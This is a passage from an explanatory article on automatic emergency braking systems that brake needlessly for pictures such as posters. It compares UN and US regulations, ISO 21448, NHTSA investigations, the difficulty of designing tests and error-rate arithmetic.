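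Manufacturers can use simulations as evidence, but a simulation would be a weak test of whether a system confuses pictures with real objects. A simulated pedestrian and a simulated poster are both computer graphics, so the result would depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduced the differences that a real camera records between a person and a poster.

Regulators know that the scenarios need improvement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan pointed out in a proposal that the original scenarios came from the regulation for heavy vehicles and that nobody had verified that they suited cars in towns. The 2021 scenarios replaced the original ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a paper on false activation that France submitted in September 2025. But the summary of a 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* mentions no change to the false-reaction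 scenarios.

The two rules also differ on whether drivers can switch the system off. The 2020 UN text says that no approval process can cover all traffic conditions, and that false braking shouldn't be bad enough to encourage drivers to switch the system off. If a car has an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on when the driver next starts the car. FMVSS 127 generally forbids an off switch. This protects pedestrians from drivers who would never switch the system back on, but if a car keeps stopping for the same billboard, its owner can only take another route or get a software update.

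### Ratings, ISO 21448 and the British approach

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, can reward performance beyond the legal minimum. Its 2026 ratings give cars credit for avoiding dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in a range of situations. None of its tests seems to use a poster, a mirror or a projected figure, so a carmaker that stopped its cars from mistaking depictions for real objects would gain little in the ratings.

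ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, fits the problem best. It covers hazards that arise when no component has failed but the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. A car that brakes for a poster is an example, since its camera, computer and brakes may all be working as designed. The older standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor.

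Under ISO 21448, developers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that lead the system to behave dangerously. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They aim to make the known hazards acceptably rare and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is also acceptable. A developer might not have thought of a person printed on a bus twenty years ago, but leaving that case out would be hard to defend after the published incidents.

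However, the standard describes a process and has no fixed road test that every car must pass. The developer decides which pictures to test and has to justify the remaining risk. That analysis is usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it included billboards.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety goal for self-driving vehicles rather than listing images they must handle. The principles used to judge these vehicles must aim to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers wouldn't make an emergency stop for a film advert, so the goal covers this error in principle. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. They could produce the independent technical findings that are missing from the incident reports published so far.

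### What the American investigations found

NHTSA has opened several investigations into unexpected braking. Three of them began with these numbers:

| Vehicles | Opened | Approximate number of vehicles | Complaints at opening | Complaints per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | February 2022 | 416,000 | 354 | 85 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, 2017–19 | February 2022 | 1.7 million | 278 | 16 |
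| Freightliner and Western Star lorries, 2017–22 | June 2023 | 250,000 | 18 | 7 |

Tesla's rate looks much worse, but complaints also depend on publicity. By May 2022, three months after the agency announced its investigation, complaints about Teslas had risen to 758. Some of the new complaints were probably about earlier events. The Honda investigation also expanded, to nearly 3 million vehicles in 2024. Honda suggested that some of its customers didn't understand the system's limits.

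No published finding from these investigations seems to identify a picture as the cause. *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (Automotive News, 2024) mentions the investigations but gives no findings. The lack of findings about pictures is weak evidence that they are harmless, because most complaints describe only what the car did.

When companies have explained false braking, they have given causes unrelated to posters or other depictions. Nissan linked some false braking in its Rogue SUV to railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false warnings and braking, which it traced to a communication fault between two computer chips.

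### Why a picture test is hard to write

A regulator could put a life-size poster beside a test track and fail any car that braked for it. Carmakers would train their software on that poster. A car might pass the test and still brake for a different advert, because pictures vary in size, subject, material, lighting and position, and advertisers produce new ones every day. A large secret set of pictures, like the one NIST used for face recognition, would be harder to train for, but it would still include only the kinds of picture its makers had thought of.

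A test that only checked whether a car ignores pictures would be dangerous, because software could pass it by ignoring real people in doorways too. Each picture would therefore need a matching test in which the car must brake for a real object, such as a dummy standing in front of the same poster.

Even that test would use a likeness of a person, and UN Regulation 152 also lets testers replace a real car with a soft target that looks like one to the sensors. Software that was excellent at recognising imitations might fail the existing tests by correctly identifying the dummy. The test therefore has to check whether a car can tell solid obstacles from flat pictures, rather than whether it can tell real people from imitations.

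### How rare errors add up

Suppose that $C$ cars each pass $k$ suitable pictures a day, and brake needlessly for a share $p$ of them. The number of needless stops in a year is

$$B=C\times k\times 365\times p$$

Nobody has published the real figures, so the inputs here are illustrative. If 10 million cars each encountered five pictures a day, and one encounter in 10 million caused a needless stop, there would be five needless stops a day, or 1,825 a year. If one stop in 100 led to a rear-end collision, there would be about 18 such collisions a year.

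An average driver in this fleet would experience one such stop in almost 5,500 years. Nearly every owner could therefore truthfully report that their car had never braked for a picture, even though the manufacturer received a new case every few hours. To bring the total below one a year, the error rate would have to be less than one in 18 billion.

Many vehicles on the road have automatic emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, an American road safety institute.

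A track test can't measure an error rate this low. If a car ignores a poster in all of $n$ independent runs, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 20 clean runs, a car's error rate could still be about 14%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take 30 million clean runs. The imaginary fleet would pass that many pictures in about 14 hours, so carmakers could estimate the rate from ordinary driving if their cars recorded each needless stop and someone checked what had caused it. A track test could still catch a car that brakes for most posters.

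### Caution and the driver behind

The reasons for caution are the unequal harms behind the braking threshold described earlier and the large expected benefits. Harris and colleagues report that NHTSA estimated its rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. A carmaker that made its system hesitate to avoid a few needless stops could reduce that benefit.

Carmakers themselves argue that regulators can demand too much caution. Honda, Nissan, Volkswagen and others told NHTSA that the high test speeds in FMVSS 127 would cause more mistaken braking, Automotive News reports. Their argument has a sound physical basis. A car travelling at speed $v$ that takes time $t$ to respond and then brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of

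$$D=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Under the 2021 UN text, a passenger car in running order must avoid a stationary car when approaching at 42 km/h, but when approaching at 60 km/h it may hit the other car at 35 km/h. FMVSS 127 requires the car to avoid contact at approach speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 14 metres to stop from 42 km/h and 42 metres from 80 km/h. At the higher speed, it therefore has to decide from three times as far away, where a pictured van is much harder to distinguish from a real one.

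NHTSA had evidence that its requirements were achievable. In one of the hardest tests, the car ahead braked sharply from 80 km/h with only 12 metres between the two cars. One of six 2023 model-year cars avoided contact in all five attempts. But that result doesn't answer the carmakers' objection, because a car that braked at every shadow could also pass. To answer it, the agency would need to report how often the same car braked needlessly on ordinary roads.

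Drivers behind a car that brakes for a depicted object bear some of the risk of its caution without having chosen it, and they can't anticipate the stop because the road ahead looks clear. If they hit the car, police may blame them for following too closely. Police may instead blame the owner of the car that stopped, who didn't design the software either, as in the Li Auto crash.

Automatic emergency braking in the following car will prevent some of these collisions, and more as older cars are replaced. But FMVSS 127 doesn't apply to vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so a heavy lorry behind may not have it, even though heavy lorries need the longest distance to stop.
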